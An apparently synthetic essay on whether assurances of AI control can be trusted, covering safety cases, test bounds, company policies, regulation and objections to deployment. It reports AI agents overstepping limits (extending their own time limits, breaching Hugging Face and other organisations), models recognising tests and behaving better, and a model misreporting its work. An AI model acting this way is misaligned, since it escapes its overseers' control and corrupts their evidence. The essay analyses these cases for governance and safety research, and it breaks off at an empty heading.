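A defender of the rules can reply that the caseworkers still prevented 50 wrong decisions, just as the Greek teachers removed part of the error in the grades. If the agency is going to use the system anyway, it should keep the caseworkers. But Green's criticism is about whether the agency should use the system at all. To decide that, the agency needs to know how many mistakes caseworkers actually catch, and Green wants agencies to produce that evidence before they rely on human oversight.

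### Limits that developers believed in

The people who build AI systems know far more about them than teachers or caseworkers do, but they can also be wrong about how much control they have. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, in 2024. The company had set time limits for the experiments, and when some ran over, the system tried to extend the limits instead of making the experiments faster.

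Two incidents in 2026 were much more serious. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed in late July, according to Anadolu Agency, that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The limits both companies relied on failed, even though both employ specialists in keeping AI systems within limits.

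Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until OpenAI found this, it could have said in good faith that it knew of no breach by its agents. A developer's clean record is therefore weak evidence of control unless someone has shown that the developer would notice if control failed.

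## Can an assurance of control be good enough to act on?

Acting on an assurance of control can be reasonable, despite the failures of overseers and developers. People board aircraft and live near nuclear power stations without proof that nothing will go wrong, and they are usually reasonable to do so. An aircraft maker has to make specific claims about a particular design, test them, and show the results to a regulator that can refuse to certify the plane. A nuclear operator also needs a licence before it starts a reactor.

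Aviation regulators approve planes without being certain they are safe. Under American and European guidance, a fault that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a new plane for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers estimate the rate from tests of the parts and an analysis of how they could fail together. They sometimes get this wrong, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. But after the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the American ban lasted 20 months. People can trust aviation partly because somebody other than the manufacturer can ground a plane.

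Some AI already faces similar scrutiny. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. Manufacturers must show evidence that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA collects reports of harm once it is on sale and can withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates this system's accountability as strong. But most of the devices did one narrow task, such as reading a type of scan, and none used generative AI. The FDA's record shows that an assurance about AI can be good enough to act on, though not yet for the general-purpose systems that cause the most concern.

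### A safety case for the grid

Companies in industries such as nuclear power often present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models could use the same method to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The standard for "safe enough" has to come from outside the safety case. Suppose parliament has decided to tolerate a one-in-1,000 chance of a major blackout on the grid each winter.

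The grid company might then claim that next winter, in the northern region, this version of the AI has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a blackout that leaves 100,000 people without power for more than two hours. It would argue that three things would have to go wrong for that to happen.

| What has to go wrong | Highest likely chance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI orders a dangerous power cut during the winter | 1 in 10 | 30 simulated winters with no dangerous order |
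| Separate safety equipment lets the order through | 1 in 20 | 60 dangerous orders sent on purpose, all blocked |
| Engineers fail to restore power within two hours | 1 in 10 | 30 unannounced drills, all finished in time |

The chance of all three is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which is within parliament's limit. The company must also state where the argument stops applying. This one covers one region, one version of the software and temperatures down to −20°C. If the company updates the software or wants to run a second region, it needs a new case.

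A critic can now point to the step she doubts. If the grid company had promised only that "humans are in control", she would have had nothing so definite to object to. She might object that the multiplication assumes the steps fail independently. If one broken sensor can mislead both the AI and the safety equipment, the equipment may let almost every dangerous order through, and the risk rises to 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or one in 100. Similarly, at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators. The operator had planned for a wave of less than six metres, but this one was about 14 metres high. The grid company could answer the critic by giving the safety equipment its own sensors.

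She should also ask who wrote the case and who reviewed it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A reviewer whose job was to find flaws in the case, and whom the company couldn't dismiss for finding them, would have been more useful than more evidence.

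### What a clean test record proves

The figures in the grid's safety case come from a simple piece of statistics. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is roughly

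p = 3/n

Thirty winters without a failure give an upper bound of about one in 10 on the chance of failure per winter, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to reach the same bound.

The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the same test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe. The grid's safety case uses three such bounds, and the chance that testing produces at least one that is too low could be as high as 15%. Still, testing the steps separately takes far less work. The company ran 120 tests, but showing a risk of one in 2,000 by testing everything together would have taken about 6,000 winters without a failure.

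A rate of one in a million can also be much worse than it sounds. At that rate, an AI that makes 2,000 adjustments an hour would make a dangerous one about every three weeks. To show that dangerous adjustments happen no more than once in ten years on average, the company would need about 526 million clean trials. Computers can run that many simulations, so the number of trials alone doesn't make this impossible.

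The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. Suppose the company tests 3 million lists of districts, all drawn from 300 simulated shortages. If the AI tends to handle a whole shortage either well or badly, the company effectively has only 300 trials, and the bound is one in 100. Or suppose one winter night in 1,000 has an ice storm, the AI fails in every ice storm, and the simulator never produces one. The AI will then fail on at least one winter night in 1,000, however many tests it has passed.

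### A system that recognises the test

Häggström argues that no finite amount of testing can cover all the situations in which a model will be used, and that people have kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after their release. Aircraft tests don't cover every kind of weather either, and the 3/n bound exists because nobody can test everything. But the bound requires a sample that resembles real use, and nobody can draw one for a general-purpose model whose users keep inventing new uses. His objection is therefore much stronger against a chatbot than against the grid AI, which does one job that engineers have studied for a century.

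His other main objection, which has no parallel in aviation, is that an AI model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Evaluators would have to trust the model before they could trust its results, which Häggström considers circular. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 30,000 of 3 million clean trials would then be evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognised every test, the trials would provide no such evidence. Rost reports that recent models do detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that giving inspectors full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs doesn't solve the problem.

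Testing itself can also be dangerous, because the testers are already using the model. Häggström points out that a model dangerously skilled at manipulation could manipulate the staff who are trying to measure that skill.

Developers reply that they don't rely on tests alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm or raise an alarm. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These measures reduce the danger of testing and, if the layers don't share a weakness, give outsiders better reason for confidence than test scores alone. But a model that could deceive the testers might deceive the monitors too, just as the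 same sensor misled both the AI and the safety equipment.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends developers track whether models realise they are being tested and set thresholds that would block further progress. This helps only if developers can tell when a model realises it is being tested, and a model might learn to hide that.

Evaluators can also look for evidence that doesn't come from tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

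1. Training did not reward the models for subverting human control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to attempt it.
3. They have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, people could detect it.

This partly breaks Häggström's circle, because the first and third claims draw on records of training and everyday use. But the third claim depends on the fourth, which may be getting harder to establish. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that the reasoning of the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

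Such testing can give a developer a strong reason to stop even when it can't give an equally strong reason to go ahead, so Häggström goes too far when he concludes that it is, strictly speaking, useless. A model that hides its faults can make a good result unreliable, but a bad result is still informative. Zvi describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

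### Promises that a company can rewrite

A developer that finds a reason to stop also has to act on it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that by March 2025, developers' safety policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

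One argument for this change is that a company's pause may do little to protect anyone if rivals will build equally dangerous systems anyway. But the new policy gives the public the least protection when the race is close, which is also when a company has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic wrote both versions, so it could replace the stricter one without anyone else's permission.

Companies do sometimes pause development, even when it is expensive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. An expensive pause is better evidence of good intentions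 than a policy document, but it doesn't bind a company any more than the document does.

The most detailed commitments are in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

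The proposed checks are quite strict. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Any of the senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. 卜 adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety in their performance reviews, and that OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

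A dissenting report is a sensible remedy for the complacency Haddon-Cave found. Zvi thinks the full list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop doesn't rest with a single level of management. The guidelines cover only training, though by November OpenAI was also describing safety reviews at later stages.

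The speed of the response matters too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules under which OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the concern is a probable breach of a critical security limit, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model might therefore continue for an hour, which is a short time for people to investigate but a very long time for software.

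All these checks depend on employees being willing to use them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, accusing them of passing sensitive information to outsiders, including an external review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers replied that they had acted within their duties, and the company denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. Mediafax reports that their letter to the board called the dismissals terrible for those who remain. Even if OpenAI was right about the breach, an employee asked to write the next dissenting report may reasonably wonder whether being thorough could put their job at risk.

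### Outsiders who can look but not stop

Independent evaluators should have less to fear. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let them work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on what each assessment needs. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that this access falls short of Altman's promise.

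Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These are fairly good terms for finding things out, but whatever Apollo reports, OpenAI would still decide whether to stop.

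The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, has a similar limitation. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure they fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit without meeting the same standard. Trump described the accord as morally binding, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), but it created no new regulatory requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive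 Orders* (2026) that the president himself called the approach "self-policing".

The accord may still have done some good, since OpenAI presented its agreements with the four evaluators as fulfilling it. But a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) explains that the federal government's review of advanced models before release, which Trump established in June, is also voluntary.

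Some rules do have legal force. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. This makes a company's promise enforceable, but the company can revise it, and the fine is small for a firm of OpenAI's size. The EU's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for statutory audits from 2028.

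Courts might also stop a system. In September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. Zvi doubted whether the case had merit. A judge would also have to assess evidence that OpenAI largely holds. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of secrecy makes it hard to verify developers' safety claims and to establish who is liable for harm.

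### Giving the checks some force

Lawmakers who want stronger assurances have to decide who does the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one developer's proposals for regulation, observes that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading laboratories. It also argues that liability for severe harm would make the other duties effective, as long as companies can't escape liability just by following the rules.

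Liability works well only for harm that a company can afford to pay for. If the grid AI caused a blackout that did $50 billion of damage, and the company was worth $10 billion, the company could pay at most a fifth of the cost, so it would have too little financial reason to prevent the blackout. For the worst risks, somebody needs the power to stop the system before the harm occurs, as aviation and nuclear regulators have.

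Some developers now seem to want common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before a model crossed any of these limits, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that fully shared human intentions could escape human control if it became too capable for people to understand.

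This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Häggström wants. But InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play. One of the measures OpenAI favours for setting the limits is how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures for this because they come from the company's internal code, so a regulator who relied on them would have to trust the developer's own measurements.

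## Why do some people reject AI deployment whatever the safeguards?

Some people would still object to deploying an AI system even if its developer accepted outside inspectors and a regulator with the power to stop the system, and produced a safety case that nobody could fault. Not all of them are categorical objectors, whose opposition no safeguard, benefit or vote would end. For example, a woman might refuse to use an image generator because the company trained it on artists' work without asking them. She may not care how safe it is, but she might happily use one that the artists had agreed to. Classifying objectors requires asking what, if anything, would change their minds.

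### Decisions that belong to people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had built an early conversational program, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain jobs, such as judging court cases, even if they can. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene.

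His first reason was that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, a prediction that a compassionate machine would refute. His second was that a machine's intelligence, however great, would remain foreign to human concerns because a machine doesn't live a human life. A human judge knows what it is to have a family and to fear losing it. Better software might predict how prison would affect a defendant, but it wouldn't give the computer a human life.

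People make a similar argument about killing. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical performance could justify it. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill resembles a verdict, which a court may not hand over to an automatic process, however accurate, because the accused has a right to have a person weigh his case. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), which welcomes many other uses of AI, the Holy See repeats Pope Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Successful tests might resolve Amodei's worry about whether Claude can choose targets reliably, but they would not answer Asaro's objection.

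The most promising reply is that the human, not the machine, makes the decision. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy the tanks in a valley has chosen to kill their crews, just as if he had used a long-range missile. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who takes the objection seriously, struggles with this point in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He thinks soldiers owe even their enemies a minimal respect, which requires some relation between killer and victim. But it is hard to explain why a robot breaks that relation if a cruise missile doesn't. The reply is weaker when the commander knows only that the weapon will pick someone to kill. It might kill a man because digging beside a road at night matched a pattern, without anyone having considered whether he should die.

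A defender of deployment can also point to the victims. If soldiers clearing a town would kill 30 civilians by mistake and machines would kill ten, a categorical objector has to accept 20 more deaths to keep humans making the decisions.

This objection applies to certain uses of AI, whether or not the system is powerful, so someone can categorically reject one use of a system without objecting to its others. In the grid case, it applies to choosing whose heating goes off in January, but not to forecasting demand. Parliament could satisfy the objector by fixing the order of the cuts itself and leaving the AI to carry them out.

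### Wrongs in the making

Other people object to what happened before the system was deployed. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, describes participants who refuse to use generative AI or who have taken their art off searchable platforms. It compares them to the Luddites, whom it sees as workers who realised that the future on offer wasn't meant for them. Working conditions are another grievance. In 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could filter such material out of ChatGPT.

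Many more people worry about AI's environmental effects. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about them, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. Americans were less concerned about the effects of meat production and air travel. But most people who worry about the environmental effects of flying still fly, so these figures don't show how many would refuse to use AI.

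To get from these wrongs to a duty not to use AI, one needs an argument about complicity:

1. The company wronged people when it made the system.
2. Whoever uses the system benefits from that wrong, or encourages the company to repeat it.
3. Doing either is wrong without a good enough reason.
4. So using the system is wrong without such a reason, however safe it is.

The obvious challenge to premise 2 is that one customer makes no difference. But suppose the company buys another 100,000 hours of badly paid labelling each time it gains 100,000 subscribers. A new subscriber has a one-in-100,000 chance of triggering the purchase, so she adds

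100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1

hour of badly paid work in expectation. Her effect is small, but it isn't zero. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that she might be accountable even if it were zero. His example is the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the outcome, yet each crew intentionally joined in. This fits a chatbot's user less well. The airmen shared a plan to destroy the city, while a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no plan in common with whoever copied the cookbook.

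Premise 3 leads to a better reply. Phones and cheap shirts are also often produced in objectionable ways, and a person who refused everything produced that way would struggle to find clothes. The objector can say that she does what she reasonably can, and an image generator is much easier to give up than clothes. That seems right, but it makes her objection weaker where people need the system more, so she has a better reason to avoid a program that draws cartoons than one that finds tumours.

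This kind of rejection is conditional, but the conditions have nothing to do with control. Licences from artists, decent wages and clean electricity would meet them. Compensation might partly meet them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Some authors may never accept the resulting models, because payment afterwards is not permission, but they could still accept a new model trained only on licensed books.

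The objection depends only on how an AI is made, so it applies equally to a toy and a superintelligence. If the grid company trained its system on its own sensor records, artists would have no grounds for complaint, though neighbours of its data centre might. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and few seem to have had any philosophical objection to AI.

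### What people lose when AI works

Even an AI system with a spotless safety record can leave people worse at something they care about. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one potentially cancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the figure for examinations done without the AI was 22.4%. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is large enough to worry about.

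If the only problem is that doctors will be unprepared when the AI fails, hospitals can make them practise without it, just as the grid company can run drills. A deeper version of the objection would apply even if the AI never failed. In *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI*, a summary of his Nature Astronomy article, Trotta (2025) argues for restraint so that academia can keep to its main purpose, advancing knowledge for humans. On this view, a machine that produced a correct theory of the universe that no person could understand would not have fulfilled the purpose of astronomy.

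A similar worry applies to politics. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that government by algorithm threatens people's ability to take part in public decisions and to understand them, even if the decisions are good. Suppose an AI could predict every citizen's vote perfectly and cast it for them. The election result would be the same, but many people would feel that they had stopped governing themselves.

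Elon University's *Poll* suggests that fears of this sort are common. The 1,005 American adults surveyed in July 2025 were considerably more negative than a group of experts about how AI will affect people's ability to learn, think creatively and make decisions. These answers are expectations, though, and the adults were also more likely than the experts to say they didn't know.

Defenders of AI can reply that people have always given up skills. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now, and few sailors want to go back. Defenders can also say that AI may strengthen the abilities it is supposed to weaken. *Against the “Against”* (2025), written with ChatGPT's help, argues that AI can speed up learning and sharpen critical thinking if people use it properly. This is a good answer to someone who wants to stop others from using AI for their own essays, but a weaker one when keeping a skill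 depends on other people. A young doctor who wants to read scans unaided can't learn how if every hospital has stopped teaching it.

Most people who object that AI replaces activities worth doing could accept it under rules about what it may take over, such as keeping it out of exams or banning it from drafting legislation. They reject it whatever the safeguards only for activities whose point is that people do them, such as voting. The objection can apply to a modest tool as easily as to powerful AI, but it doesn't extend to tasks such as balancing a power grid, which few people would miss doing by hand.

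### Respectable safeguards

Some objectors think safeguards can make matters worse. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made this point in a 2019 satirical paper. They described an algorithm that selects old people to be ground into food, then improved it until it was fair, accountable and transparent. These improvements don't make the algorithm acceptable to any reader. If a government really proposed such an algorithm, a committee to make the selection fairer would only help the proposal look like an ordinary policy.

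Tobacco companies, for example, sold "light" cigarettes that gave off less tar when machines tested them, but smokers inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers. The cigarettes were no safer in practice, and they gave worried smokers a reason not to quit.

In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), Guest, Suarez and colleagues, a group of 18 mostly Dutch scholars, also compare AI with tobacco. They argue that AI companies' rhetoric harms universities, and that scientists have come to regret their part in earlier products that companies pushed on the public. A Leiden University seminar summary with the same title (2026) complains that chatbots arrive bundled with software updates, without consent, and that staff and students have had no say. Guest and colleagues end by suggesting that universities could work towards a ban, as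 societies did with smoking in public places, according to *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, which disagrees with them.

*Against the “Against”* objects that the paper it answers treats all use of AI as uncritical. That paper's title seems to leave room for critical adoption, but its comparison of AI with smoking leaves very little, since nobody recommends smoking, even critically. Downes (2025), a researcher on online learning, thinks the paper attacks the wrong target. The paper argues that university values such as openness and diversity should limit the use of AI. He replies that those values themselves need defending, and that attacking AI instead helps their opponents.

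The worry about respectability also can't justify rejection by itself. If safeguards would make a system acceptable, then the respectability they give it is deserved. The objector must already have some other reason to think the system should not exist, and the discussion has to return to that reason. The worry does explain why she won't sit on the committee. It also rests partly on an empirical assumption, that safeguards keep bad systems in use longer. This was probably true of light cigarettes, but it is less plausible for an AI system that an agency will use anyway.

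Critics say the same about inviting the public to take part. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that participation becomes "participation-washing" when people have no real power over the decision, and it calls for mechanisms that turn their deliberation into influence. One test is whether the participants could have said no. If the grid company asks residents how the AI should word its blackout warnings, but would switch it on whatever they said, the meeting does little more than make the decision look democratic. People who object to this would be satisfied by a vote that could stop the project, so their rejection is conditional.

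A company's reputation for caution can attract the same suspicion. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build the technology it warns about. A company might answer that it can honestly fear a technology and still think it better to be among those who build it, and the report of its pauses is some evidence of sincerity. The statement's signatories disagree about AI itself. They include Nate Soares, who wants superintelligence stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting progress to go faster. The statement rejects one company's claim to trust and says little about whether anyone should deploy AI.

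### A system that nobody could control

The remaining objection, the only one directly about safeguards, is that nothing people build could restrain a system far more capable than they are. It therefore applies to superintelligence, and perhaps to systems approaching it, but not to a grid AI that does one job.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has argued for years that superintelligence is uncontrollable, thinks people can gain safety only by giving up control, so no system offers both in full. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop. A car under the passenger's complete control stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. A car with some discretion waits until it can pull over safely. A third car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and takes him to a rest area, and a fourth doesn't wait for instructions but drives him to the gym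 because he needs the exercise. Yampolskiy may be right about the extremes, but most people would say the passenger still controls the car that pulls over safely, because it does what he wanted.

Alfonseca and colleagues offered a mathematical argument in 2021. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that can examine any program and always say correctly whether running it will harm people.
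2. Take any harmless calculation, and write a program that carries it out and then, if it ever finishes, harms somebody.
3. This program does harm only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer also reveals whether the calculation finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every calculation, whether it will finish.
5. So the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that works on every possible program. Some programs are easy to check, such as one that counts to ten and stops, which will clearly finish. Similarly, a developer needs only one superintelligence that people can show to be safe, and might design it to make that possible. But developers don't build today's models that way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that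 a model's behaviour emerges from automated training, which sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would act in a new situation. They add that developers still can't stop users from talking models into forbidden answers, which ought to be a much easier problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known version of this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their claim, as Scher and colleagues quote it, is narrower than the title and covers superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. It might not hold for a system built with a different technique or a much better understanding. Yampolskiy goes further and doubts that any technique would work. His claim is also about what is possible,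 so a convincing proof that people could control such a system would give him a reason to drop it. Such a proof could not change Asaro's mind, because he doesn't claim that the weapon will disobey.

Someone who is certain that nobody will ever solve the problem will vote the same way as a categorical objector. But research could settle her disagreement with the developer, and she has no reason to oppose that research unless it is itself dangerous.

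Many informed people think she is too pessimistic. Scher and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, which means most put the chance below 10%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of a superintelligence. He still believes a good outcome is possible, though he thinks the industry will probably have to behave very differently to achieve it. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their argument then depends on how much risk developers may impose on everyone else, and they don't need to show that control is impossible.

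Their proposed remedy is also conditional. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22 until the problem was solved, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models. The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

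The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025, has drawn support from people with several of these objections. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement is therefore a conditional rejection. In Hardin's announcement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

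Another signatory, the actor Stephen Fry, says there that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. If he means this literally, no evidence could count against the claim, but a ban based on that definition would achieve very little. A developer who built a brilliant and perfectly controllable machine could say that the ban didn't apply because the machine wasn't a superintelligence. The statement avoids this problem by defining superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

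It is unclear how many people have signed the statement. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures for it. In late July, the statement's own website showed 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. The two figures can't both be right unless they count different things.

#### Why it asks for both

Scientific consensus would deal with the danger, but not with the economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and dignity that the signatories' preamble also mentions. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner could still make everyone else's work worthless, and scientists have no special right to decide whether the rest of us should accept that. Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies here too.

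Public buy-in alone would be just as inadequate, because companies can produce it by advertising, and a public persuaded that way could be quite wrong about the risk. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who remembers hearing there that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it build the technology.

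#### Who could say that the conditions were met

The statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree. An international panel like the one on climate change could report what researchers think, but many of those who know most about advanced models work for the companies that want to build them. The wording also requires more than a technical finding, since researchers might agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely and still doubt that a company in a race *will* build it that way. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a coalition published in March 2026, calls for independent overseers with the authority to prohibit and override highly autonomous systems. Such overseers could judge the company as well as the method. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the US and China would be the first members of the governing council. That might make a halt enforceable,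 but most of the world's people would have no say in when the halt ended.

Strong public buy-in is vaguer still. It could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament, in one country or in all of them, and the statement sets no threshold. As evidence that buy-in is missing now, the institute cites a poll it commissioned from Bryson Gillette Insights, which questioned 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. A campaigner's poll can still be accurate, though the campaigner chooses the questions and how to present the answers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted development as fast as possible and counted everyone else as an opponent, including people with no opinion.

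The headline figure of 64% also combines two groups. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% thought it should wait until it was confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher. If the 30% meant what they said, support for developing superhuman AI in the United States could never rise above 70%, however good the science became. But many of them may have said "never" because they couldn't imagine it being made safe and controllable. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that only 17% said "never" about AI at the level of a human expert. So many people object to how capable the system is, not to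 the fact that it is a machine.

#### What the critics say

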